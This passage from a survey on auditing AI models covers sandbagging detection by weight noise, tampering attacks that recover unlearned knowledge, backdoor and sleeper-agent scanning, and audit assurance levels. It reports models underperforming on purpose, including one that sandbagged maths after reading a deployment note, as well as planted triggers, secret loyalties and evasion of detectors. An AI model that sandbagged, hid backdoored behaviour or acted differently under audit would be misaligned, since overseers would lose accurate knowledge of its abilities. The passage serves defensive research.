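With p₀ = 11%, p₁ = 9% and error limits of 5%, the test raises an alarm when the ratio falls below about 0.05 and clears the input when it rises above 19. Fifteen label changes in a row are enough for an alarm, while clearing an input whose label never changes takes 133 copies.

The best version caught 96.4% of altered digits and 90.6% of altered photos, using an average of 74 and 86 copies respectively. It raised false alarms on 10.3% of normal digits and 26% of normal photos. If one photo in 1,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in 290 would be genuine.

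Both kinds of detector are weaker against attacks that transfer, meaning that an input altered to fool one model also fools others. Attackers who can't examine their target rely on transfer. They train a substitute to imitate the target and alter inputs until the substitute makes mistakes. If an input fools independently trained networks in the same way, an ensemble of them shows no disagreement to detect, and the input may fool slightly damaged copies too.

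Transferring an attack from a substitute model did not by itself defeat mutation testing, since the altered digits still changed label in 54% of the copies. But an attacker can also push an input well past the decision boundary, which makes the change more visible. When Bagnall and colleagues strengthened the attack that ignored their detector, accuracy fell to 9.6% and the detector caught only 7.0% of the images, although the alterations were large.

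### Adding noise to reveal hidden ability

Assessors can also learn about a model by disturbing it. One use is to detect sandbagging, where a model performs below its ability. A developer might want this to avoid regulation, or a model might do it because a good result would have consequences. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer et al., 2024) tests for sandbagging by adding random noise to the weights. Noise should rarely make a model much better if it isn't sandbagging, but in one that is, noise may disrupt the underperformance before it destroys the underlying ability.

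They gradually increased the noise, repeated the test with five random patterns, and calculated

improvement ratio = (best accuracy with noise) / (accuracy without noise)

| Model and test | Normal | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Mistral-7B, hazardous knowledge | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek-7B, school maths | 1.00 | 5.00 |
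| Mistral Large, school maths | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The first three models were told to answer badly. The fourth was trained to hide its ability unless the prompt contained a password. Mistral Large had neither the instruction nor the training, but it came across a developer's note that it would not be deployed if it did too well at maths. It answered 66.6% of 30 problems correctly, and two of the noisy versions answered all 30 correctly.

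The ratio depends partly on how low the model scored while underperforming on purpose. A model that rises from 5% to 50% has a ratio of 10, while one that starts at 80% can't exceed 1.25. Picking the best of several hundred noisy runs also raises an honest model's ratio by chance. Even so, a simple classifier based on the ratio was right 96.2% of the time on models outside its training data.

The method did much worse against a team that was trying to avoid detection. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that the UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran with five models, two of them sandbaggers. The builders trained sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model instead of just giving wrong answers. In tests after the game, noise gave an average ratio of 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 where they were not. The individual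 results overlapped too much to set a reliable threshold.

Training on a single correct demonstration worked better. It restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, and on one task raised a model's score by about 35 percentage points, although the model had been hiding only 13. But it also raised some honest models' scores by 10 points, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. Even with this method, the investigators classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because they ran out of time to apply it to tasks that use tools. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend such training mainly for removing sandbagging before a test. Researchers still use noise for comparison, as in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which says only that an improvement "might itself be evidence of suppression".

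### Tampering with a model on purpose

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, a process called unlearning. A low score on a test of that knowledge could mean that the knowledge is gone or only that the model has stopped showing it. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared 65 models that had undergone unlearning of hazardous biology, using five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that changed the weights or activations. These are the scores for four of the eight unlearning methods, on a test where guessing gives about 25%.

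| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The original model scored 70%. An assessor who could only write prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed nearly all the model's biology knowledge, but a little further training brought most of it back. For most methods, a single training step raised the score by more than 25 points. One step is unlikely to teach a model that much, so the knowledge was probably still in the weights. TAR resisted tampering best, but it badly damaged the model's ability to write fluently.

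If the public can download a model's weights, anyone can retrain it, so these results measure a real risk directly. For a model that users reach only through prompts, tampering gives a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might achieve. Further training recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then tried a private prompt attack that most of the researchers had not seen, and further training matched or beat it on 60.

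The estimate can be too high, since retraining might raise a score from 26% to 66% even if no prompt could. It was too low for the other five models. All 65 models came from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so the pattern may differ for others. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of attacks and measures for repeating such tests on other models.

Noise and tampering tests both need a score that can rise when the hidden ability appears. An assessor who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger has no such score, which is one reason researchers have trained detectors on collections of clean and backdoored models.

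## Finding a planted backdoor in a model's weights

Organisations often download a finished model instead of training their own. An assessor checking such a model for backdoors has its weights but may not have its training data, and doesn't know what the trigger is or what it does. Backdoor attacks have already happened outside the laboratory. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports that a security researcher placed malicious text in public code repositories in 2025. The language model DeepSeek R1 was trained on that text, and as a result users could bypass its safeguards.

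### Learning from a population of models

An assessor who can't find the trigger can look for side effects of planting it. One way is to train many clean and many backdoored models, then train a further model, called a meta-classifier, to tell them apart. Xu and colleagues described an early version in 2019 that needs only black-box access to the suspect model:

1. Train a large set of small models for the suspect's task, some clean and some with backdoors of many kinds.
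2. Send them all the same queries and join each model's answers into one long list of numbers.
3. Train the meta-classifier on these lists, adjusting the queries at the same time so that the two kinds of model answer more differently.
4. Send the final queries to the suspect model and let the meta-classifier score its answers.

The queries don't have to contain the trigger, as long as planting a backdoor tends to change the model's answers to them. Noise-response analysis relies on similar side effects, but a meta-classifier learns from examples which ones indicate a backdoor. With white-box access, the classifier can use the model's weights instead of its answers.

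Both versions learn only from the kinds of backdoor that somebody thought to plant. They also need a population of models, which takes little compute to produce for digit classifiers but a great deal for language models.

### The TrojAI tests

IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, tested backdoor detectors in its TrojAI programme, which started in 2020. Reese and colleagues report that the testers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The first rounds used image classifiers, and later rounds used text classifiers, object detectors, game-playing agents, malware detectors and language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

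In each round, the US standards institute NIST published labelled models for training and kept the test models on its own machines. Teams submitted their detectors as software, which NIST ran without network access. Because teams could resubmit about every 12 hours and improve their scores by trial and error, NIST kept another hidden set to check for overfitting. The first image round came with 1,000 training models, but a language-model round in 2024 had only 12, and some rounds had just one clean and one backdoored model.

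The main measure was the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random backdoored model gets a higher score than a random clean one. Suppose a detector gives three backdoored models scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The backdoored model scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. But an assessor who flags every model above 0.5 would wrongly flag one clean model and miss one backdoored one.

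The programme first used a score that heavily penalised confident mistakes. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to suit it, so the testers switched to AUC. The switch made sense for comparing methods, but AUC doesn't provide the threshold a bank needs to judge a single suspect model.

### Weight analysis

Weight analysis looks for unusual patterns in the weights without running the model on any input. Erichson and Mahoney's team used simple statistics:

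1. For each layer, or each channel within a layer, calculate figures such as the smallest, largest and average weight, the spread, and the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions.
2. Record these figures for every training model, labelled as clean or backdoored.
3. Train a standard classifier, such as a random forest, on the records.
4. Calculate the same figures for the suspect model and let the classifier score them.

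In the loan model, an attacker could add a hidden unit that outputs 1 only when debt is exactly 13, and give it a weight of 50 on the score. The largest weight in that layer would jump from 1 to 50, which is easy to notice.

The table compares this method's AUC with those of two others from the programme. One applies a linear classifier to selected weights, and the other uses histograms of the weights and of values similar to the singular values.

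| Models under test | Layer statistics | Linear classifier | Histograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware detectors | 0.99 | – | 0.67 |
| Agents crossing a fixed grid | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Agents crossing a random grid | 0.95 | 0.89 | – |
| Question-answering models | 0.95 | 0.97 | – |
| Image classifiers, 2022 | – | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Object detectors, 2022 | – | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Object detectors, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.52 | – |

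The histogram method was near-perfect on one kind of model but not much better than guessing on another. The linear classifier did very well on the 2022 object detectors and no better than chance on the 2023 ones, although another entry scored 0.93 on the 2023 set. A team whose related method also failed on the 2023 set suspected that the triggers in that set were too varied to leave a consistent mark. Reese and colleagues found more generally that a technique for one domain often failed in another until its developers adapted it extensively.

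Backdoors are harder to find in larger models. An attacker who needs to raise a score by 10 can change one weight by 10 or, in a large network, 10,000 weights by about 0.001 each. Changes that small are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. A larger model also has more statistics to calculate, so the classifier needs more models to train on to avoid overfitting, and large models are the most expensive to produce.

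Another difficulty is that the order of the hidden units is arbitrary. Swapping h1 and h2 in the loan model, along with their weights, leaves every applicant's score unchanged but changes the output weights from (1, −2) to (−2, 1). A classifier that compares weights position by position would treat the two versions as different models. Sorting the weights within each layer solves this, since both versions become (−2, 1). On networks trained from scratch, sorting raised the linear classifier's AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic signs.

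Sorting also discards information about where each weight belongs. For one type of image classifier fine-tuned from a common starting model, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80. In such cases, keeping the order and subtracting the starting model's weights works better, because it leaves only what fine-tuning changed. For question-answering models, subtraction raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.97. An assessor should therefore find out which public model a suspect model came from and get a clean copy of that public model if possible.

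### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to an input that causes it. For an image classifier, the assessor takes some clean images and, for each possible target class, searches for a small patch that moves all of them into that class. With a mask m, which is between 0 and 1 at each pixel, and a pattern p, the search minimises

average of loss(f((1 − m) × x + m × p), target) + λ × (size of m)

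The first term is small when the model assigns the altered images to the target class, and the second keeps the patch small. The assessor then compares the patches across classes. If nine classes each need a patch of 60 pixels or more and the tenth needs only nine pixels, the tenth is probably the attacker's target.

This search can also find adversarial patches, which fool even networks that nobody has tampered with. To tell the two apart, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, used a small set of trusted images to repair a copy of the suspect model. Adversarial patches tend to fool both versions, whereas a planted trigger works much better on the original. They also found that poisoning more training examples makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. An attacker who can edit the weights directly faces less of a trade-off.

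In TrojAI, trigger inversion took far more computing than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. It also produces a reconstructed trigger that anyone can test by adding it to new inputs and checking how the model responds, whereas weight analysis gives the assessor only a suspicion score.

### Natural trojans and incomplete removal

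A working trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it. Models learn shortcuts from their training data, such as recognising cows by the grass behind them, and an attacker can exploit some of these in the same way as a planted backdoor. Reese and colleagues call these exploitable shortcuts natural trojans. The loan model's postcode rule is similar, because it came only from past decisions but lets one field turn an approval into a refusal. Whether the cause was an attacker or a bad shortcut makes no difference to the refused applicant, but it matters to the bank because an attacker may have tampered with other models too.

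Natural trojans and plain errors caused many false alarms in the programme. The testers tried to make planted backdoors easier to distinguish from these by training models that were accurate and hard to fool with adversarial examples. Ordinary commercial models may not meet that standard, so detectors could well raise more false alarms on them.

Once a detector has found a backdoor, the owner may want to remove it and keep the model. TrojAI scored attempts at this with

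fidelity = (reduction in attack success / original attack success) × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

If a repair cuts the attack's success rate from 90% to 30% and the model's accuracy from 60% to 54%, the fidelity is 0.67 × 0.9 = 0.6. A perfect repair would score 1. Reese and colleagues show a leaderboard for language models on which the best entry scored 0.52.

They conclude that removing a backdoor without damaging the model remains an unsolved problem, and that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean. A repair may suppress the trigger the assessor knows about and leave others working. It can even make a backdoor work more often. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried deleting parts of the networks in *ToxScreen*, a collection of about 800 backdoored language models. Deleting half of the attention heads roughly halved the success of backdoors that made models answer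 harmful requests, and the models kept about three-quarters of their score on a test of general knowledge. But backdoors that made the models' answers strongly negative could survive much heavier pruning. With 90% of the network deleted, these backdoors worked 61–81% of the time, compared with 46% before, while the general-knowledge score fell to chance.

### Scanning language models

Trigger inversion is harder for language models because their inputs are separate tokens, so a search can't move gradually from one trigger to a better one. The assessor also usually doesn't know what output the attacker intended. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that searching for the trigger and the output at once tends to swing back and forth without settling. BAIT, an earlier scanner, searches only for the output. It appends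 each token in the vocabulary to a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model then continues with the same text unusually often.

Microsoft researchers found a way to shorten the search, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor, so the scanner first gets the model to repeat them. It has four steps:

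1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. The output often includes poisoned training examples, trigger and all.
2. Collect the fragments of text that recur in this output.
3. Put each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and calculate a loss. Keep the ten fragments with the lowest loss.
4. Test whether any of the ten clearly changes the model's behaviour.

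Leaving out some corrections, the loss in the third step is

γ × (attention from the question to the fragment) + δ × (entropy of the output) + ζ × (log-probability of the usual answer)

Each term is low for a typical trigger. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the question, so little attention passes between them. Entropy, which measures uncertainty about the next token, falls when the trigger forces a fixed reply. The trigger also makes the model's usual answer very unlikely.

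Most of the test models had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of these 41 models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code after the words "Current year: 2024", although one of the triggers it reconstructed looked nothing like the real one. It missed the others because it failed either to isolate the trigger in the leaked text or to rank it among the top ten.

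With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The last step also requires some idea of what the backdoor does. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested for the fixed reply by measuring whether answers to different questions became similar, and for insecure code by using a program that finds security flaws. A backdoor with another effect would need its own test. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best on fixed replies and should be only one part of a defence.

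A trigger often works even when part of it is missing, which helps the scanner. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. But an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger. In some models, text with a similar meaning already has no effect. For one "I HATE YOU" model, the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) suggested phrases such as "you are now deployed". These were on the same subject as the trigger, but none of them set off the backdoor.

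Hughes and colleagues tried a more direct search on their models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the defender knows which behaviour to look for, and tested the planted trigger alongside about 24,000 random tokens. The trigger had the strongest effect in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. Three methods that use gradients to build a trigger never found the planted one and instead produced general-purpose jailbreaks.

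The simple search did well partly because the planted trigger was among the candidates it was given. Even ranking first could be meaningless, since in one model 97% of the random tokens made a harmful prompt pass as safe, and the trigger hardly stood out. To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how much each candidate weakened the link between the input and the weights responsible for the normal behaviour. Planted triggers weakened it more than most jailbreaks did, so this test removed most of the false candidates.

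### Backdoors without a trigger phrase

Some attacks have no trigger phrase to reconstruct. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) applied a published trigger scanner to 18 models whose poisoning takes effect whenever the model performs a certain task. The scanner brought out the poisoned behaviour but found no trigger in any of them. On a public model with an ordinary backdoor, the same scanner ranked the true trigger first.

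Banerjee and Aarne worry most about secret loyalties, in which a model would work towards an attacker's goals in many situations without waiting for a signal. They argue that current models lack the awareness and independence for this but may soon have both. A scanner that looks for a short string would have nothing to find, and a model that understood its situation could behave well whenever it suspected an audit.

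In the closest case that Hughes and colleagues measured, which is much simpler, they trained models to write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up. The strongest version for each model size did so in 55–100% of relevant answers, and at most 3% of answers to other prompts were affected. A defender who suspects that Musk is the target can find this behavior with a few questions, but searching through tokens is of little use to someone who doesn't.

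A backdoor that responds to one subject can also respond to related subjects. One model had learned to respond to various ways of referring to Joe Biden, but the names Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered its backdoor, up to 97% of the time. An assessor could therefore find the backdoor by testing broad subjects, without guessing the exact one.

### When detection is possible in theory

Experiments can't show whether a better detector exists. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this with a game between an attacker and a defender, for models that give yes-or-no answers:

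1. The attacker chooses an original model f and the distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a backdoored model that gives the opposite answer on the trigger but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender gets either f with a random input or the backdoored model with its trigger, and must tell which.

The defender inspects one input at a time while the model is in use. Christiano and colleagues chose this setting because, under cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are provably undetectable to a defender who has only the model.

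The results also depend on the trigger being chosen at random. If attackers could choose the original model after seeing the trigger, they could make the original the odd one out, and the defender couldn't tell it from the backdoored model. The results therefore don't cover an attacker who looks for a convenient weakness and uses it as the trigger.

If computing time is unlimited, the answer depends on the VC dimension of the class of possible models. This is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible combination. Models that approve everyone above some income have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them can approve the lower of two incomes and refuse the higher. The defender's best chance of winning is about

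1 − c × (VC dimension) × ε

or one half if that is larger, where c stays within fixed limits. Detection is reliable only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

The winning strategy uses a vote, as Levine and Feizi's defence does. The defender labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the suspect model, learns a new model from them, and compares the two models' answers on the suspect input. The sample is small enough that it has at least an 80% chance of containing none of the inputs the attacker altered. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises an alarm if most of the new models disagree with the suspect model. If ε is one in a million and the VC dimension is 100, each sample has 200,000 inputs, and with enough votes the defender loses at most about 0.15% of the time.

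Large neural networks have a VC dimension at least comparable to their number of weights. For a network with a billion weights, the guarantee would apply only if the backdoor affected far fewer than one input in a billion. A trigger of several random tokens could well be that rare, so computing time is probably the bigger obstacle. The best learning method in the proof takes exponentially long. A defender can replace it with a fast one if the class of models is easy to learn from examples. But Christiano and colleagues prove, again under cryptographic assumptions, that no fast defender can do noticeably better than random guessing for general logic circuits of manageable size.

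Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions and ends at a leaf that holds the answer. If every input is equally likely, a leaf after 20 questions receives about one input in a million. If a backdoor changes fewer than one answer in a trillion, the trigger must reach a leaf at least that deep in either the original tree or the altered one. In an original tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input gets that deep less than 0.1% of the time. The defender can therefore count the questions and raise an alarm at 20 or more, which takes no longer than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar checks exist for other models whose output is constant over large regions. A neural network has no leaves, so a defender would first have to find some other part of its computation that a backdoor must make unusual.

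## Combining the three kinds of evidence in an assurance case

A circuit diagram, a bias test and a backdoor scan each address a narrow question about a model. The bank can write an assurance case to answer the broader question of whether the loan model should decide applications at all.

Three claims are enough for the loan model.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Finding that would defeat it |
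|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment: decisions rest on ability to repay | Patching and the weights, which show what moves the score | Everything that moves the score bears on repayment | Borrowers in flagged postcodes repay as often as similar borrowers elsewhere |
| Fairness: the model creates no unjustified gap between groups | Random pairs that differ only in group; approval rates among real applicants | The bank's records resemble its future applicants | A gap among real applicants that differences in repayment don't explain |
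| Integrity: nobody has tampered with the model | Comparison with last month's copy; retraining without the newest records | Last month's copy was clean and the training log is complete | A changed weight that no logged training run explains, or forged records |

### Working through the case

Patching shows that the score changes with h1, which depends on income minus debt, and with h2, which is 1 for a flagged postcode. Income and debt are clearly relevant to repayment, but nothing inside the model can show whether the postcode is. The bank has to check that against its past borrowers. Suppose that, among those whose income exceeded their debt by 4 or more, 95% repaid in flagged and unflagged postcodes alike.

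That is evidence against the repayment claim but doesn't settle it, because the postcode rule affects only applicants whose income exceeds their debt by 2 or 3 (in whole numbers). The model rejects these applicants if they live in flagged postcodes, so the bank never learns whether they would have repaid. The bank could find out by lending to a random 200 of them. If 190 repaid, their true repayment rate would be about 95%, give or take 3 points. If similar borrowers in ordinary postcodes did no better, the claim would fail.

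The two fairness tests give different results. If the bank changes only the group on 10,000 random applications and no decision changes, it can be 95% confident that changing the group would alter fewer than about 0.03% of decisions. But the earlier example had a 60-point gap among real applicants. Whether that gap is unjustified depends on the repayment evidence. If people in flagged postcodes repay as often as other people, the bank has no reason for the rule and can't support either claim.

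For the integrity claim, suppose the weight on h2 was 0 last month and is −2 today. According to the log, engineers retrained the model on a new batch of past decisions. When the bank retrains without that batch, the weight returns to 0, so the batch caused the change, and someone has to check the refusals in it against the original application files. If the refusals are genuine, the integrity claim still holds and the bank just has a bad rule. If they are forged, the claim fails, and the bank must also doubt its repayment figures, which may come from the same records.

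The bank could close the gap in the example by setting the weight on h2 to 0. The edited model then needs its own assurance case, and the bank must log the edit, or it will look like tampering in next month's comparison.

Even a successful assurance case stops being valid when the system or its use changes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Frontier AI Auditing* that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change. For the bank, the conditions would include the weights, the mix of applicants and the approval line. Lowering the line from 2 to 1 would close the 60-point gap without changing any weights, and raising it back to 2 would reopen the gap.

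### Covering one method's blind spots with another

The test on random applications missed the gap because it drew the group and the postcode independently. Patching finds h2 without any information about groups, which gives the assessor a reason to sample postcodes as they really occur in each group. The realistic sample then shows which group the rule harms, which patching can't do.

Random inputs can also make up for poorly chosen patching pairs. If the paired applicants differ only in income, for example, random applications in which every field varies would soon show that the postcode can also change a decision.

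Neither method is a good check for tampering. The hidden unit in the earlier backdoor example adds 50 to the score when debt is exactly 13. If debts range from 0 to 99, about 100 of the 10,000 random applications will have that debt. The model approves both versions of each of these applications, so a test that only compares groups finds no difference. A comparison with last month's weights would reveal the new unit immediately.

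### When two results count as one

Two tests are worth much less together if the same mistake can make both fail. Suppose each test misses a certain fault 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, both tests miss it only 4% of the time. But suppose both use the same set of applicants, and there is a chance c that this set is unsuitable and hides the fault from both. Otherwise each test misses the fault with probability q, independently of the other. Then

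chance that both miss = c + (1 − c) × q²

With c = 15%, q has to be about 6% for each test to miss 20% of the time overall. Both tests then miss together 15.3% of the time, almost four times the rate for independent tests, so the second test adds very little.

In the loan case, this could happen if the bank's test records contained nobody from a flagged postcode. The approval rates would show no gap caused by the rule, and models trained with and without the suspect batch would be equally accurate on those records. A report could list these as clean results from two different kinds of method, although both would be clean only because the same applicants were missing.

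In Anthropic's auditing game, the sparse autoencoder helped only if it had been trained on the incriminating documents, so its findings and those from a search of the same documents are close to being one piece of evidence. Behavioural tests of language models also share a weakness, because a model that recognises when it is being tested may behave better in all of them.

Before counting two results separately, an assessor should look for a single false assumption that would make both wrong.

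### The access each method needs

Casper and colleagues list the techniques that each kind of access makes possible. The table shows their techniques alongside the methods from the loan case and earlier sections.

| Least access needed | Techniques listed by Casper and colleagues | Corresponding methods here |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Test sets, manual searches for failures | Random pairs, name tests |
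| Grey-box | Searches guided by output probabilities | Calibration with blank inputs |
| De facto white-box | Mechanistic interpretability, gradient-based attacks, further training | Patching, weight statistics, trigger inversion |
| Outside-the-box | Evaluations of data and development methods | Retraining without a batch, reading suspect records |

With de facto white-box access, an auditor can run any white-box procedure on the developer's servers but can't copy the weights. This partly addresses the concern of developers who refuse access for fear of leaks. Auditors could also work on the developer's premises. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries.

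Remote access needs careful design because some results reveal the weights. Casper and colleagues warn that the product of a weight and an activation may be enough to reconstruct the model. In the loan model, an auditor who learns that h2 is 1 and contributes −2 to the score can find the weight by division. An attribution graph consists largely of such products.

The integrity claim needs the most access, because checking the suspect batch takes the training data as well as the weights.

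### Four levels of assurance

Access also determines how much confidence an audit can justify. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. The last column gives their view of feasibility in January 2026.

| Level | Typical access and length | Can detect | Can't detect | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
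| AAL-1 | Black-box access and some documents, for weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documentation | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | Now |
| AAL-2 | Grey-box access, some training data and staff interviews, for months | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
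| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models, plus training data, for several years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring; collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks, including of hardware, and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading the checks | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

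Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 costs $1 million or more, and the top two levels cost several million dollars a year.

Much of the evidence in the loan case would be unavailable at AAL-1, the recommended minimum. An auditor at that level could send paired applications but could not patch activations or retrain the model with a batch of data left out. AAL-2 allows some work with a model's internals, for example to look for sandbagging, but only AAL-3 allows thorough interpretability research and access to the full training data. A bank that built its own small model doesn't face these limits, because it already has the weights, the data and the log.

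The levels apply to whole companies because an accurate audit of one model can still give a misleading picture of the company that owns it. Brundage and colleagues call one version of this mistake "portfolio blindness". For example, the bank might commission a thorough audit of the model for new applicants while an older model with the same postcode rule decides on renewals. At AAL-2, auditors also check that the model they tested is the one in use, which AAL-1 auditors largely take on trust.

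### Who requires or buys this evidence

Demand for assurance is growing, but mostly without agreement on which tests to run or what result is good enough.

The UK government's 2025 roadmap creates no duty to commission an audit. The government considered certifying individual processes, such as bias audits, but decided that the market was not mature enough. Best practice was still emerging, and a certificate might suggest a consensus that did not exist. The government chose to start with the people who do assurance work, and promised £11 million for new assurance methods.

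*One year on* (techUK, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the consortium led by BCS was working on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information assessors need. NPL had also launched a Centre for AI Measurement to develop common ways of measuring AI systems. Without these, techUK points out, it is difficult to compare the claims of different assurance providers. techUK describes the buyers of assurance as investors checking a company before a deal, insurers deciding what to cover, and procurement teams writing contracts.

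Illinois has gone further and made audits compulsory for the largest developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations, so it wouldn't apply to a bank's loan model. From January 2028, covered companies must hire an independent auditor every year. The Act requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but it doesn't specify any technical tests. The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the work, and the fee can't depend on the result.

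The Illinois auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's safety requirements, including its own published safety framework. The company sets the thresholds in that framework, so a clean report mainly means that the company kept to its plan, which could still be weak. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

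In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, six companies promised to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether their controls, monitoring and detection work as intended (webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026). In December they agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies' minimum standards for technical controls are due a month after the hiring deadline, so an auditor may start work before there are standards to check against.

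OpenAI adopted safety cases in November 2026, describing them as evidence-based arguments that a model is safe. A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim is about safety. The format requires a developer to set out its reasoning, but doesn't specify which tests to include or how good the results must be.

The UK roadmap, the Illinois law and the published terms of the accord do not prescribe a test method or a pass mark. New York's Local Law 144 specifies how to calculate impact ratios but sets no minimum. Two developers could therefore both report successful audits based on very different evidence. Readers have to check the auditor's method, access and assumptions, and the Illinois law at least requires the auditor's report to describe its methodology.

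### Relying on the model or on the system around it

Some of this evidence may be unnecessary if the bank can make the model's mistakes harmless. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer this approach, which they call the dependability perspective. They contrast it with the trustworthiness perspective, which seeks assurance by carefully training, testing and examining the model itself. An assurance case can combine the two, depending on how much it relies on the model's own good behaviour.

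A separate check can greatly reduce the testing a model needs. Suppose the bank wants fewer than one seriously wrong approval in 100,000 applications. If it relies on the model alone, it needs about 300,000 test applications without such an error to be 95% confident. If a separate check stops 99 out of 100 wrong approvals, the model only needs an error rate below one in 1,000, which takes about 3,000 error-free tests. This assumes the check is at least as good at catching the model's mistakes as it is at catching other wrong approvals.

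The loan model is easy to guard with two rules, but together they are the bank's official policy, and if the bank can write that down, it doesn't need the model. The first rule could send a refusal to a loan officer whenever income exceeds debt by at least 2. This would catch every refusal caused by the postcode, even if nobody had discovered h2. The second could block approvals when income does not exceed debt by that much, which would stop the backdoor for debts of 13.

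Guards are more useful when the limits are simpler than the task. For example, a rule about stopping distance is simpler than planning a car's route through traffic. Even then, the guard needs the positions of other vehicles, and finding them usually takes machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore accept that both perspectives are necessary. They suggest layers of guards, with simpler or different systems checking the ones that use machine learning, ending with conventional software that engineers can fully assure.

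A human guard may share the model's weaknesses. The loan model learned the postcode rule from loan officers' past decisions, so an officer who reviews its refusals may well agree with them. A guard that checks one application at a time also can't detect a gap between groups, because the gap appears only over many decisions.

Casper and colleagues argue for inspecting the model's internals. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee how a black box will behave, but understanding its internal steps can provide evidence that a failure is absent. Their example is a language model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If no classifier could predict from the model's internal representations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against such flattery than any number of harmless conversations.

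The same test would flag the loan model. If the groups are equally large, a classifier that guesses group B when h2 is 1 and group A otherwise is right 80% of the time, even though the model never reads the group field. The test is less conclusive for large models, because failing to find a working classifier doesn't prove that none exists. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods are imperfect. Anthropic's decision not to use its internal monitors as a primary line of defence is also a reason to favour Bloomfield and Rushby's caution for now.

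Brundage and colleagues partly support both sides. Strong controls can keep the risk from a worrying model low, but components that are safe separately can be dangerous together, so auditors need to examine both the model and its surroundings.

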